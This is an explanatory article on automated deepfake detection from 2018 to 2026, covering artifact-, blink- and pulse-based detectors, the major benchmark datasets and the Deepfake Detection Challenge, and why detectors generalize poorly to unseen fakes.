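# Automated deepfake detection and its failures on unseen fakes

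## The first detectors, from 2018: visual flaws and signs of life

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording, usually of a person, that a neural network generated or altered. The word dates from late 2017, when members of a Reddit forum began posting videos with celebrities' faces on other people's bodies. Free software soon let people with no training in computer science make such videos. Researchers in image forensics, the study of whether pictures are authentic, began writing programs to detect them. These deepfake detectors examine only the file, not who posted it or where it came from.

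Since 2018, detectors have scored very well on fakes like those in their training data and much worse on fakes made with newer tools or found in real circulation. The earliest detectors already showed this pattern. Their designers mostly picked the cues by hand, so it is fairly easy to see what they assumed about the fakes in each case and how the assumption failed.

### Making a face swap

Most deepfakes of 2018 were face swaps, usually made with an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. Lutz and Bassett (2021), in *DeepFake Detection with Inconsistent Head Poses*, describe how a forger uses this method to swap faces. The forger collects pictures of two people, A and B, and trains one encoder on both of them but a separate decoder for each. Because both people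 share the encoder, its numbers come to represent what all faces have in common, such as an expression and a direction, while each decoder supplies the features of its own person. To put A's face on B, the forger runs a frame of B through the encoder and then through A's decoder, which produces A's face with B's expression.

*Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses* (Yang, Li and Lyu, 2018) describes how software puts the synthetic face back into the frame. The software first finds facial landmarks (fixed points such as the corners of the eyes) on the original face, moves that face into a standard position and crops it to 64 by 64 pixels for the network. Afterwards it reverses the transformation to place the synthetic face over the original, and smooths the seam. Only the middle of the face changes, while the outline of the head, the hair and the background remain real footage.

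### From a file to a verdict

A detector for such videos typically finds the face in each frame and crops it. It then turns the crop into numbers, either measurements the designers chose or values a neural network learned to compute. A classifier trained on labeled examples combines these numbers into one score for how likely the file is to be fake. For a whole video, the detector may average the scores of the frames. It labels the file fake if the score is above a threshold.

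Suppose a detector gives four fakes the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five real videos the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it catches three of the four fakes, a recall of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five real videos, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but recall falls to 50%. Researchers often prefer the AUC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real file. In this example, the fake scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

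A detector with a high AUC can still misclassify many videos. If all its scores rise on a new kind of footage, it can still rank fakes above real videos while scoring most of the real ones above the old threshold, and so labeling them fake. A detector generalizes if it stays accurate on files that differ from its training data, and the real videos can differ as well as the fakes.

### Traces of the pasting

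In *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts*, Li and Lyu (2018) started from the fact that the decoder outputs faces at a fixed size. Software has to enlarge, shrink or rotate each face to fit the frame, which leaves its resolution slightly different from that of the skin and hair around it. Forensics researchers call such a trace an artifact.

Li and Lyu trained their detector without using any deepfakes. They collected 24,442 photos of real faces and, during training, turned half of each batch into imitation fakes. To make one, they cut out the face, rescaled it to a random size, blurred it, and warped it back into place. The network received each face with its surroundings so that it could compare the two. This method saved time, since training a deepfake model took about 72 hours on a graphics processor. Li and Lyu also hoped their detector would generalize better,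 because a network trained on one tool's fakes may learn to detect only that tool's fakes.

They tested on UADFV, a set of 49 real videos and 49 fakes made from them, where their best network reached an AUC of 0.974 on single frames. On a second collection, DeepfakeTIMIT, the same network scored 0.999 when the generator (the model that made the fakes) worked with 64-pixel faces and 0.932 when it worked with 128-pixel faces. All four networks they tried did worse on the larger faces, and the weakest dropped from 0.846 to 0.574. These drops are expected if the cue is a mismatch in resolution, because that cue depends on generators producing small faces of a fixed size and fades as the faces get bigger.

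Yang and colleagues, from the same university, looked for geometric mismatches. When A's face is swapped onto B's head, A's decoder may not put the eyes and nose exactly where B's were. Across 795 pairs of 64-pixel images, the facial landmarks moved by 1.54 pixels on average. The outer contour of the face still belongs to B, so the middle of a swapped face and its edge should imply slightly different head positions.

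To measure this, the program locates 68 facial landmarks and searches for the 3D rotation and position at which an average head, projected onto the image, best matches them. It does this once with landmarks from the whole face and once with only the central ones. The two fits give two head directions, v_a and v_c. The cosine distance between them, 1 − (v_a · v_c) / (‖v_a‖ ‖v_c‖), is zero when they agree. For real images the distance was mostly below 0.02, and for most fakes it was between 0.02 and 0.08. Yang and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on the full differences in rotation and position between the two fits, using 35 real and 35 fake videos from UADFV. On the remaining 28 videos, its AUC was 0.890 per frame and 0.974 per video. On 493 images from a challenge run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, its AUC was 0.843.

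The idea is attractive because it is easy to understand. When Lutz and Bassett repeated the work, they also got a near-perfect AUC of about 0.98 on UADFV. On four newer collections, including FaceForensics++, the original model scored between 0.46 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. Retraining it on each collection never brought its score above 0.63.

Lutz and Bassett found two causes. First, every fake in UADFV carries the face of the actor Nicolas Cage. When they gave the model 111 authentic photos, 56 of them of Cage, it reliably marked the genuine pictures of Cage as fake. The second cause was geometric. The landmarks of a face lie nearly in a plane, so they project to almost the same points whether the head is seen from the front or, impossibly, through the back of the skull. In 96% of the training frames, at least one of the two fits had produced the impossible solution, and fake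 frames were four times as likely as real ones to have exactly one fit flipped. Correcting this error lowered the AUC on UADFV from 0.98 to 0.88. The classifier had relied on shortcuts, features that separate real from fake in one dataset but have nothing to do with forgery.

### Blinking

Other researchers looked for things that a living body does and a generator leaves out. Li, Chang and Lyu (2018), in *In Ictu Oculi*, looked for blinking. A resting adult blinks about 17 times a minute, for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds each. By their estimate, a photo taken at a random moment has a 7.5% chance of catching a blink, and people seldom put those photos online. A decoder trained on pictures from the web therefore has almost no examples of closed eyes to learn from, so the person in the fake rarely blinks.

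Their program aligns the face, cuts out the eyes and passes them to a network that estimates whether the eye is open or closed in each frame. The network also uses information from earlier frames, which helps when a single frame is ambiguous. They labeled 50 half-minute videos frame by frame, trained on 40 and tested on 10, and reached an AUC of 0.99 for telling open eyes from closed ones. This figure does not measure how well the program tells fakes from real videos. They also made 49 deepfakes, but reported no recall or false-positive rate for them, only an example in which a real clip shows a blink within six seconds and a fake shows none.

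Blink detection relies on a lack of closed eyes in the generator's training photos, which a forger can change. Li and colleagues acknowledged that skilled forgers could produce realistic blinking. Five months later, Li and Lyu pointed out that adding photos with closed eyes to the training set would be enough, and in 2021 Lutz and Bassett described more recent deepfakes as being trained this way.

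### The pulse

A heartbeat seemed harder to fake because forgers can't see it. Each beat pushes blood into the skin of the face. Blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so the skin changes color in a way that cameras can detect but is too slight for viewers to notice. Recovering the pulse from these changes is called remote photoplethysmography, or rPPG.

Software first marks a patch of skin, say a cheek, and averages the red, green and blue values over all its pixels in each frame. Averaging reduces the noise of single pixels and leaves three curves over time. The simplest methods keep only the green curve. A common alternative, CHROM, divides each color by its average over time, forms X = 3R − 2G and Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B, and returns X − αY, where α is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. CHROM is less affected by changes in lighting. A filter can then discard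 everything outside the frequencies of a human heart, roughly 0.7 to 4 Hz, or 42 to 240 beats a minute. Finally, the software compares patches. The same heart supplies both cheeks, so their curves should rise and fall together.

Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019) built the best-known detector of this type, *FakeCatcher*. They assumed that generators preserve neither the agreement between regions of the face nor the steadiness of the signal over time. They extracted six curves, one green and one chrominance from each cheek and from the middle of the face. They began with the easy task of deciding which video in a pair was real and which was the fake made from it. Their best comparison was right for 99.39% of pairs from FaceForensics, whose fakes all came from one generator.

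Judging a video on its own was much harder. A classifier using 126 hand-chosen measurements was right on 75% of short segments. The researchers then divided the middle of the face into 32 patches, stacked the patches' curves and frequency spectra into one image, and trained a small neural network on these "PPG maps". Its accuracy per video was 96% on FaceForensics, 94.65% on its successor FaceForensics++, 91.50% on the celebrity face swaps of Celeb-DF, and 91.07% on 142 videos the researchers had gathered online.

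In each of those tests, the training and test videos came from the same collection. When they came from different collections, accuracy ranged from 67.61% to 97.92%. It was lowest when the detector was trained on FaceForensics and tested on the online videos. Training on FaceForensics++, which has fakes from four generators, raised that figure to 84.51%, so variety in the training fakes mattered. On Celeb-DF, the detector caught 99.41% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 23.60% of the real videos, an imbalance that overall accuracy doesn't show. Ciftci and colleagues attributed the false alarms to factors such as head movement and lighting, and to the surplus of fakes in that dataset.

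Demir worked at Intel, which announced FakeCatcher as a product in November 2022, saying it returned a result within milliseconds and was 96% accurate. Intel intended it for social media platforms screening uploads and news organizations checking footage, according to ETCentric's *Intel Promises 96 Percent Accuracy with New Deepfake Filter* (2022). The research paper reported the same accuracy on FaceForensics, but five points less on videos gathered online, which are closer to what a newsroom receives. In July 2023, reporters for the BBC's *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos* tried the system on a dozen or so clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden, some real and some deepfakes from MIT, mostly with altered lip movements. They found it "pretty good" at spotting the fakes, but a dozen clips are too few to confirm a recall of 96% or measure a false-positive rate.

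### Heartbeats in fakes

Ciftci and colleagues expected their method to fail once someone trained a generator to imitate a pulse, but ordinary face swaps were enough to defeat it. Seibold and colleagues (2025) filmed twelve people in a studio, recorded the heartbeat of some of them with an electrocardiogram, and made 858 face swaps with the one-encoder, two-decoder method, plus 32 with a real-time tool called DeepFaceLive. They extracted the pulse over ten-second windows and subtracted the background signal to remove noise. The average error in the extracted heart rate was 1.80 beats a minute in the real videos. In the fakes it was 1.85 and 3.24 beats, measured against the heart rate of the person in the driver video, the footage that the forger started from.

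The pulse in a good face swap is the real pulse of the driver, the person whose face was replaced. Presumably the encoder passes on faint changes of color along with the expression. The test conditions were favorable (people sitting still, even light, high-quality video), and in older fakes from FaceForensics++ the match with the driver's heart rate was erratic. But deepfake video has been improving, and a detector that only checks for a plausible heartbeat will accept these fakes as real.

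Seibold and colleagues note, however, that blood reaches different parts of the face in an anatomical pattern, and a fake may inherit the overall rhythm without getting that pattern right. They trained a network on local maps of blood flow and got an AUC of 0.874 in preliminary experiments. FakeCatcher also compares regions of the face, so the discovery that fakes can inherit a pulse doesn't by itself refute it.

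It is unclear whether such detectors respond to blood at all. A result in the FakeCatcher paper hints that they may not. The detector separated 88.51% of pairs using only signals at normal heart rates, but 94.92% using only frequencies above 4.68 Hz, or 280 beats a minute. Checking is difficult because many widely used deepfake datasets don't include a measured pulse, as *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) points out.

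Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance*, got around this by testing where the useful signal comes from. They used talking-face fakes, which animate a single still photo from a sound recording. There is no driver video whose pulse could carry over, so the theory behind pulse detectors should hold best here. A plain CHROM curve separated real from fake with an AUC of 0.998, whether it was taken from the face or the background. A specialized pulse extractor, which should have done better, reached only 0.869. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes barely helped them pass as real (2.5% did, against 2.0% without it). Shuffling the frames destroyed the signal, which suggests that it was a flicker from one frame to the next. On face swaps, where the background is real footage, the face carried more information than its surroundings (0.888 against 0.720), but the heart-rate band alone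 gave only 0.547.

To find the source of the flicker, Harraq and Aldwairi regenerated 199 real videos from their own frames. The AUC for telling the regenerated videos from the originals was as high as 0.931 when a generator animated the face from the first frame only, but 0.582 when it rebuilt each frame from itself. Harraq and Aldwairi hypothesize that the flicker arises because nothing ties the small color errors in one synthetic frame to those in the next. The curves also reflected where a video came from. Detectors trained on Celeb-DF++, a larger successor to Celeb-DF, flagged over 99% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake.

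The test used only about 100 real videos of nine people. It covered the researchers' own detectors, which were similar in design to published ones, and one published system, DeepFakesON-Phys, but not FakeCatcher. DeepFakesON-Phys got an AUC of 0.575 on the talking faces, though its developers had reported 0.999 on Celeb-DF face swaps, according to Harraq and Aldwairi's earlier *PulseGuard* (2026). Seibold's local maps would need the same controls, a run on the background and a run with shuffled frames, before anyone could attribute their 0.874 to blood flow.

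## Shared datasets and the Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2019–2020

UADFV, a collection used for several of the first detectors, held just 49 fakes, all made with one program. A network that learns its own cues needs many more examples, and researchers who test on different collections can't easily compare their results. In January 2019, universities and companies began publishing much larger collections that anyone could use to train and test detectors.

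### FaceForensics++

For *FaceForensics++* (2019), Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues collected 1,000 YouTube videos containing 509,914 frames. They hand-picked clips in which the person looks almost straight at the camera and nothing covers the face, because their forgery software failed or left strong flaws on other footage. They then ran four programs on these videos, producing 4,000 fakes.

Two of the programs swap faces. FaceSwap uses ordinary computer graphics to fit a 3D template to the landmarks of one face and render that face onto another person's head. The program called DeepFakes uses the autoencoder method. The other two perform reenactment, which keeps the person's identity but changes the expression. Face2Face builds a 3D model of the face and, for each frame, copies 76 expression values from a video of someone else. NeuralTextures trains a network to render the face, partly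 using feedback from a second network trained to distinguish its output from real images. Researchers call a generator trained this way a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In FaceForensics++, NeuralTextures alters only the mouth.

Social networks compress uploaded videos, which removes fine detail. Rössler and colleagues therefore prepared each video in a raw version, a lightly compressed one that looks almost identical, and a heavily compressed one. They used 720 videos for training, 140 for tuning and 140 for testing.

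Their best detector was built on Xception, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. They replaced its last layer with two outputs, real and fake, and trained it further on single frames cropped to the face and a margin around it. For comparison, they showed 60 images to each of 204 people, mostly computer science students, for two, four or six seconds per image. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

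| | Raw | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, face only | 99.26 | 95.73 | 81.00 |
| Xception, whole frame | 82.01 | 74.78 | 70.52 |
| Hand-designed noise statistics | 97.63 | 70.97 | 55.98 |
| People | 68.69 | 66.57 | 58.73 |

Xception beat the human viewers at every compression level, although they saw only a still image for a few seconds, which is less than a careful viewer of a video would have. People did worse than chance on NeuralTextures, which changes little of the picture. Analysis of noise statistics, a classical forensic technique, worked almost perfectly on raw video but fell below human accuracy under heavy compression.

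Rössler and colleagues also set up a public benchmark with hidden answers. They resized and compressed 1,000 additional videos in undisclosed ways, then picked a difficult frame from each. The fakes came from the same four programs, yet Xception's accuracy was only 70.1%. It detected between 80.67% and 96.36% of the fakes, depending on the program, but wrongly flagged 47.6% of the real images. Some of these false alarms may have occurred because the detector labeled an image fake by default whenever its software lost track of the face.

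### Tests on other fakes

In a cross-manipulation test, researchers train a detector on fakes made by some programs and test it on fakes made by another, ideally with real videos from the same source. In a cross-dataset test, they train it on one collection and test it on another, so the people, cameras, compression and real footage all change too. This is closer to how someone would use a detector, but researchers can't tell from a low score which of the changes caused it.

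For *Celeb-DF*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) made 5,639 face-swapped videos from 590 YouTube videos of 59 celebrities. They thought the fakes in earlier collections looked much worse than those circulating online, so they changed the usual autoencoder method to remove the visible flaws. They enlarged the synthetic face to 256 by 256 pixels and matched its colors to the surrounding skin. They also reshaped the mask that blends the face into the frame, to avoid double eyebrows and hard edges, and smoothed the motion of the facial landmarks to reduce flicker.

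The Celeb-DF paper then tested existing detectors on the new dataset without retraining them. Xception trained on raw FaceForensics++ videos had an AUC of 0.997 on that collection's autoencoder fakes and 0.482 on Celeb-DF, slightly worse than guessing. The version trained on lightly compressed videos fell from 0.997 to 0.653, and the one trained on heavily compressed videos fell from 0.955 to 0.655. The face-warping detector scored 0.569 on Celeb-DF.

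Better fakes explain only part of the drop. On the cruder 128-pixel fakes of DeepfakeTIMIT, Li and colleagues got an AUC of 0.540 from the Xception trained on raw video and 0.944 from an identically designed one trained on lightly compressed copies of the same videos. The raw-trained version had probably come to depend on very fine traces that compression removes.

Scores on Celeb-DF have since risen. *Celeb-DF++* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors trained on FaceForensics++. Their average AUC on Celeb-DF was 0.748 per frame and 0.809 per video, and the best detector reached 0.899 and 0.957. But part of this progress was specific to Celeb-DF. On the paper's extended collection, which covers 22 forgery methods, the same detector's AUC fell to 0.717 per frame, close to the average of 0.696.

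They also ran a cross-manipulation test, training eight detectors only on Celeb-DF's own face swaps. The detectors' frame-level AUC averaged 0.717 across 21 other methods, ranging from 0.512 on a program that animates a face from sound to 0.892 on a reenactment program. Even among other face-swap programs, it ranged from 0.634 to 0.860. The real videos still came from the original collection, so unfamiliar real footage can't explain these differences.

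### How shortcuts arise

Training adjusts a network until its scores match the labels, so the network can learn any feature that separates real from fake, whether or not it has to do with forgery. If every fake comes from one program, the network can identify them all by how that program blends the edge of a face. That trace does come from the forgery, but another program may not leave it. Rössler and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem within their own collection. All their detectors did worse on NeuralTextures, and they attributed the drop to its more varied artifacts. DeepFakes, by contrast, always finishes with the same blending steps, so its artifacts are consistent.

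A shortcut, by contrast, has no connection to forgery. If the fakes were saved one more time than the real videos, a network could get a perfect score by recognizing the extra compression. It would later flag any real video that someone had downloaded and reposted. Differences in software settings, cameras or backgrounds between the two groups can have the same effect. Rössler and colleagues made their fakes from the real videos in the collection, which removes some of these differences, but the fakes still pass through additional software.

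Detectors can also use people's faces as shortcuts. Celeb-DF has about 96 fakes for each of its 59 people, so a large network can memorize who appears in them, much as the head-pose detector learned to treat Nicolas Cage's face as a sign of forgery. The collections stayed this small because the usual face-swap method needs a new model for every pair of people, and training one took about a day on a graphics processor.

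Testing a detector on held-out videos from the same collection doesn't reveal its reliance on shortcuts, because those videos were made with the same programs and settings as the training videos and often show the same people. More varied training data helps by making each shortcut less reliable. If the network relies on a cue that works for only one program or face, it misclassifies other examples, and training pushes it away from that cue.

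### The challenge and its data

In September 2019 Facebook, now Meta, announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition with $1 million in prizes. Its partners were Microsoft, several universities and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition. The next month Facebook's researchers released a trial set with videos of 66 people and fakes made with two methods, described in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019). They tested an Xception detector on this set after training it on FaceForensics++ and tuning it to avoid false alarms. Of the videos it flagged, 93% were fake, but it caught only 8.4% of the fakes.

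They accepted such a low recall because deepfakes are rare among the videos people upload. If one video in a million is fake, a detector that catches every fake and wrongly flags only 0.1% of real videos produces about 1,000 false alarms for each fake it finds. This problem is harder to see in test collections, where a large share of the videos are fake.

The full collection was far larger than any before it. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Facebook paid 3,426 people to appear in 48,190 videos, shot indoors and outdoors without professional lighting. All agreed to let the company alter their faces. Because time and computing power were limited, only 960 of them appear in the published collection. It contains 128,154 ten-second clips, of which 104,500 are fake. The fakes required 6,683 face-swap models, each for a pair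 of people who looked alike.

The organizers counted eight forgery methods, but not all were distinct ways to swap faces. Two were the same autoencoder working at 128 and 256 pixels, and it produced most of the fakes. One pasted a morphed face from the most similar frame of another video, and three used GANs. The other two were a filter that sharpened finished swaps and a program that changed the voice, which the competition didn't count as a deepfake.

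Contestants could train on 119,154 of the clips, showing 486 people. A public test of 4,000 clips showed 214 others and included fakes from StyleGAN, a generator absent from the training data. Teams could submit a program, see its score on this test and try again. The final ranking depended on a hidden test of 10,000 clips. Half of these came from Facebook's filming of 260 new people, and the other half were real videos and deepfakes from the internet. Half the clips in each test were fake.

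The organizers blurred, rotated, recompressed or otherwise altered about 79% of the filmed test clips, sometimes adding moving text or pictures of faces on top. In the hidden test, they also used social media filters that put a dog's nose or a crown of flowers on the person. They stamped the logos of deepfake YouTube channels on genuine clips only, to expose any program that had been trained on YouTube videos against the rules and had learned to treat the logos as a sign of a fake.

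The filmed half of the hidden test had new people and new disturbances, but all its face-swap methods also appeared in the training data, so only the internet half could show how the programs handled unfamiliar deepfakes.

### Scoring by log loss

For each clip, a program had to give a probability that it was fake. The organizers ranked the programs by log loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

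Here n is the number of clips, pᵢ is the predicted probability that clip i is fake, and yᵢ is 1 if the clip is fake and 0 if it is real. Only one of the two terms counts for each clip, so the formula averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A lower score is better. A fake scored at 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, while one scored at 0.01 adds 4.605, so a single confident mistake can outweigh dozens of good answers.

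A detector that gives every clip a 0.5 probability of being fake always has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. About 40% of the submissions did worse than that on the hidden test. The winner scored 0.428.

### The results

The competition closed in March 2020 with 35,109 submitted models from 2,114 participants. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) put the best accuracy on the public test at 82.56%. The engineer Selim Seferbekov won on the hidden test, where his model was 65.18% accurate. The two figures belong to different models, since Seferbekov's had placed fourth on the public test. They were easy to confuse. According to VentureBeat, Facebook's chief technology officer told reporters that "the winning models were 82% accuracy".

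The rest of the ranking also changed. The table shows the five winners' ranks on the public test and their hidden-test log loss for each source of clips.

| Team | Public rank | Whole hidden test | Filmed clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4280 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| 2. WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| 3. NtechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| 4. Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.4348 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
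| 5. The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

All five scored well on the filmed clips but close to 0.693, the log loss from always answering 0.5, on those from the internet. Of the five, NtechLab scored best on the filmed clips and worst on the internet ones, where it did worse than if it had always answered 0.5. Repeated submissions may also have distorted the public ranking, because a team that keeps whichever version does best on the same 4,000 clips is selecting partly for luck.

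The two headline figures, 82.56% and 65.18%, are probably not accuracies. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) gives the same numbers as "average precision", a different measure. In *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*, Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay reran the winning programs on the 5,000 filmed clips of the hidden test, and Seferbekov's classified 92.68% correctly. For its accuracy over all 10,000 clips to be 65.18%, it would have had to classify 38% of the internet clips correctly, far worse than guessing. The 65.18% figure looks like a conversion of Seferbekov's winning log loss, 0.42798, since e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518. That would make it the geometric mean of the probabilities the program gave to the correct answers. Converted the same way, 82.56% would correspond to a log loss of 0.192, which is in the range of the winners' scores on filmed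 clips.

### How the winners worked

The winning programs were more like Xception than like the detectors with hand-chosen cues. Meta AI reported that all five used EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks already trained on other pictures, and were trained further on the challenge data alone. Most combined several networks. Seferbekov's program took 32 frames from a video, cropped the faces and passed them to seven EfficientNets.

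The winners also altered their training images to keep the networks from depending on a few details. Many removed parts of the face, such as the eyes or mouth, so that the networks had to use other parts of the image. Another technique, mixup, blends a real face with a fake one and uses the proportion of the blend as the correct answer.

None of the leading programs used classical forensic methods, such as checking for the noise pattern a camera's sensor leaves in its pictures. Meta AI suggested that either these methods don't work for this task or few contestants used them. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* also left the matter open. The FaceForensics++ results support the first explanation, at least for compressed video, since heavy compression had reduced the accuracy of detection based on noise statistics to 55.98%.

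### Unsolved, or a partial success?

Meta AI called deepfake detection "still very much an unsolved problem". Dolhansky and colleagues agreed in their paper on the dataset, but concluded that a model trained only on it could generalize to real deepfakes. They based this conclusion on the half of the hidden test set that came from the internet, where the best submissions reached an AUC of 0.734 and an average precision of 0.753. Average precision is the share of flagged clips that are fake, averaged over thresholds as recall rises. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on both measures.

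With an AUC of 0.734, the programs still ranked internet clips better than chance, so they had learned something that applied to fakes Facebook hadn't made. Their log loss could still be near 0.693 because their probabilities were no longer trustworthy, and log loss penalizes misplaced confidence while AUC doesn't.

As further evidence, Dolhansky and colleagues reported that submissions that did well on the filmed clips tended to do well on the internet clips too. This is less persuasive, because so many submissions did no better than giving every clip the same answer that comparing all of them mostly separates working programs from broken ones. Among the five winners, the two with the worst log loss on the filmed clips had the best log loss on the internet clips.

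Trabelsi and colleagues tested the winning programs on 1,000 real and 1,000 altered videos from FaceForensics++. Four of them classified between 70.60% and 81.04% correctly, down from over 90% on the filmed challenge clips. The program from Eighteen Years Old got 92.04%, about the same as before. The researchers left that program out when they combined detectors, to avoid a possible bias. Combining the others helped somewhat, but the best combination reached 84.48%, still below their individual scores on the challenge clips.

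The winning program's usefulness would have depended on the threshold its user set. On the internet clips, when the threshold was so high that the program caught only a tenth of the fakes, 98.03% of the clips it flagged were fake. Lowering the threshold to catch nine-tenths reduced that share to 53.89%, which means the program wrongly flagged about 77% of the real clips. The strict setting would suit an investigator who wants a few strong leads from a batch of suspicious videos. But it still wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the real clips, an estimate based on roughly five clips. At that rate, a platform that screened a million genuine uploads would wrongly flag about 2,000.

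## The search for cues that carry over, 2020–2026

The winners of the Deepfake Detection Challenge let their networks use any differences they found between the training fakes and the real clips, and many of these proved useless on videos from the internet. Other researchers studied how generators work and looked for a step that many of them share, hoping that a detector that searched for traces of that step would recognize fakes from generators it had never seen.

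### The seam around a pasted face

The face-swap and reenactment programs of 2019 created faces in different ways, but most finished by blending the new face into an existing frame. In *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019), researchers at Peking University and Microsoft built a detector that looks for signs of this blending. A camera's sensor and software leave faint patterns of noise and compression that run fairly evenly through a photo. A pasted face has its own patterns, so the patterns change at the seam even where the colors match.

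The researchers write a blended image as

I = M·F + (1 − M)·G

Here F is the new face, G is the original frame, and M is a mask that gives each pixel a value from 0 (only the original frame) to 1 (only the new face), changing gradually at the edge of the face. The detector has to draw the boundary map B = 4M(1 − M). Inside the pasted face M is 1 and far outside it M is 0, so B is 0 in both places. Halfway across the seam M is 0.5 and B reaches its maximum of 1. The map should therefore show a bright outline for a forged face and be blank for a real one. A small classifier turns the map into a score.

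Like the face-warping detector of 2018, this one can learn without deepfakes. For each real face, the software finds 100 others with similar landmarks, picks one at random, matches the two faces' average colors and blends them through a randomly deformed mask. The software can then derive the correct map from the mask it made.

When trained only on such blends, the detector had an AUC of at least 0.981 on each of the four forgery programs in FaceForensics++. On Celeb-DF it scored 0.748, while an Xception trained on real FaceForensics++ fakes scored 0.362. Much of the improvement came from the training images. An ordinary Xception trained on the blends, with no boundary map, averaged 0.959 on FaceForensics++, against 0.985 for the full method. Xceptions trained on one program's fakes averaged between 0.749 and 0.834. The map helped more when the training data was narrow. When the same network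 was trained only on autoencoder fakes, adding the map raised its average from 0.695 to 0.906.

*Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (2022) describes a harder kind of practice fake. Software makes two copies of one photo, slightly changes their color or fine detail, and blends one into the other through a deformed mask. Both copies show the same face in the same pose, so the network can't rely on mismatched features and has to find subtle differences across the seam. The reasoning was that face swaps would improve until they resembled their targets this closely. In a comparison of published results in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025), the method has a per-video AUC of 0.932 on Celeb-DF but only 0.724 on the Deepfake Detection Challenge data.

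Compression weakens the seam. Face X-ray's AUC on FaceForensics++ was 0.874 under light compression and 0.616 under heavy compression. Some fakes have no seam at all. The Face X-ray researchers warned that their method might fail on wholly synthetic images, and some newer face-swap programs, such as SimSwap, also generate the entire frame, including the background. Yan, Yao and colleagues (2024) responded with *DF40*, a new collection made with 40 forgery methods: 10 for face swaps, 13 for reenactment, 12 that generate a whole face and 5 that edit features such as age or hair.

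On DF40, the self-blending detector's AUC was 0.810 for face swaps and 0.678 for wholly generated faces. Yan and colleagues suggest that it can catch some fakes without a seam because its practice fakes are so close to real photos that it learns in detail what real faces look like and flags anything unusual. But its AUC was only 0.342 on faces from the image generator Midjourney 6, so it usually rated them as more authentic than the real photos. A missing seam would only explain an AUC near 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Xception trained on face swaps scored 0.384 on the same images, so some difference in image quality may have misled both detectors.

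### Copies in the spectrum

A generator that makes a whole image leaves no seam, but it usually builds the image by upsampling, or enlarging, a smaller grid of numbers. A GAN, for instance, starts with a small grid and doubles its width and height several times. Upsampling leaves a trace in the image's spectrum, which measures how much of the image consists of gradual changes in brightness and how much of rapid ones.

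Take a row of two pixels with the values (3, 1). Its Fourier transform is (4, 2), where 4 is the sum of the pixels and 2 is the difference between them. To double the row's length, a generator can insert a zero after each value, which gives (3, 0, 1, 0). For a row of four pixels, the transform at frequency k is

Xₖ = x₀ + x₁e^(−πik/2) + x₂e^(−πik) + x₃e^(−3πik/2)

The second and fourth pixels are zero, so this reduces to Xₖ = 3 + (−1)ᵏ. For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the result is (4, 2, 4, 2), which is the original spectrum twice. The same happens at any length. When a row of N pixels grows to 2N, pixel n moves to position 2n, and the factor e^(−2πik·2n/2N) equals e^(−2πikn/N), which repeats every N frequencies.

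When a generator enlarges an image by inserting zeros between pixels, the image's frequency spectrum repeats. For example, a row of two pixels, (3, 1), has the spectrum (4, 2), while the enlarged row, (3, 0, 1, 0), has the spectrum (4, 2, 4, 2). The second 4 measures the fastest possible alternation, from each pixel to the next, and ordinary photos contain little of that. Generators therefore apply a filter that fills in the zeros. If the filter repeats each value, the row becomes (3, 3, 1, 1) and the second 4 drops to 0. The filters that a GAN learns don't usually remove the repeated spectrum completely, and the remainder can appear as a faint checkerboard in the image and as regularly spaced bright points in its spectrum.

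In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), Frank and colleagues found such patterns in the frequency spectra of images from several GANs. They traced the patterns to upsampling and showed that even simple classifiers could use the spectra to detect the fakes. In *CNN-Generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now* (2020), Wang and colleagues instead trained an ordinary image-recognition network on pixels. The training fakes came from a single GAN, ProGAN, and some of the images were blurred or compressed at random. The network also detected fakes from many other generators of the time. One plausible reason is that upsampling left a shared trace in their images.

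Later detectors often added frequency analysis to a pixel-based network. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, Aliyev and Rustamov (2026) tested whether this helps when the training videos already cover several levels of compression. They added two streams of frequency information to a small EfficientNet, one computed from blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and the other from the phase of the Fourier transform, which gives the position of each wave's peaks. Under heavy compression, the full design's AUC was initially 0.0366 lower than the plain network's.

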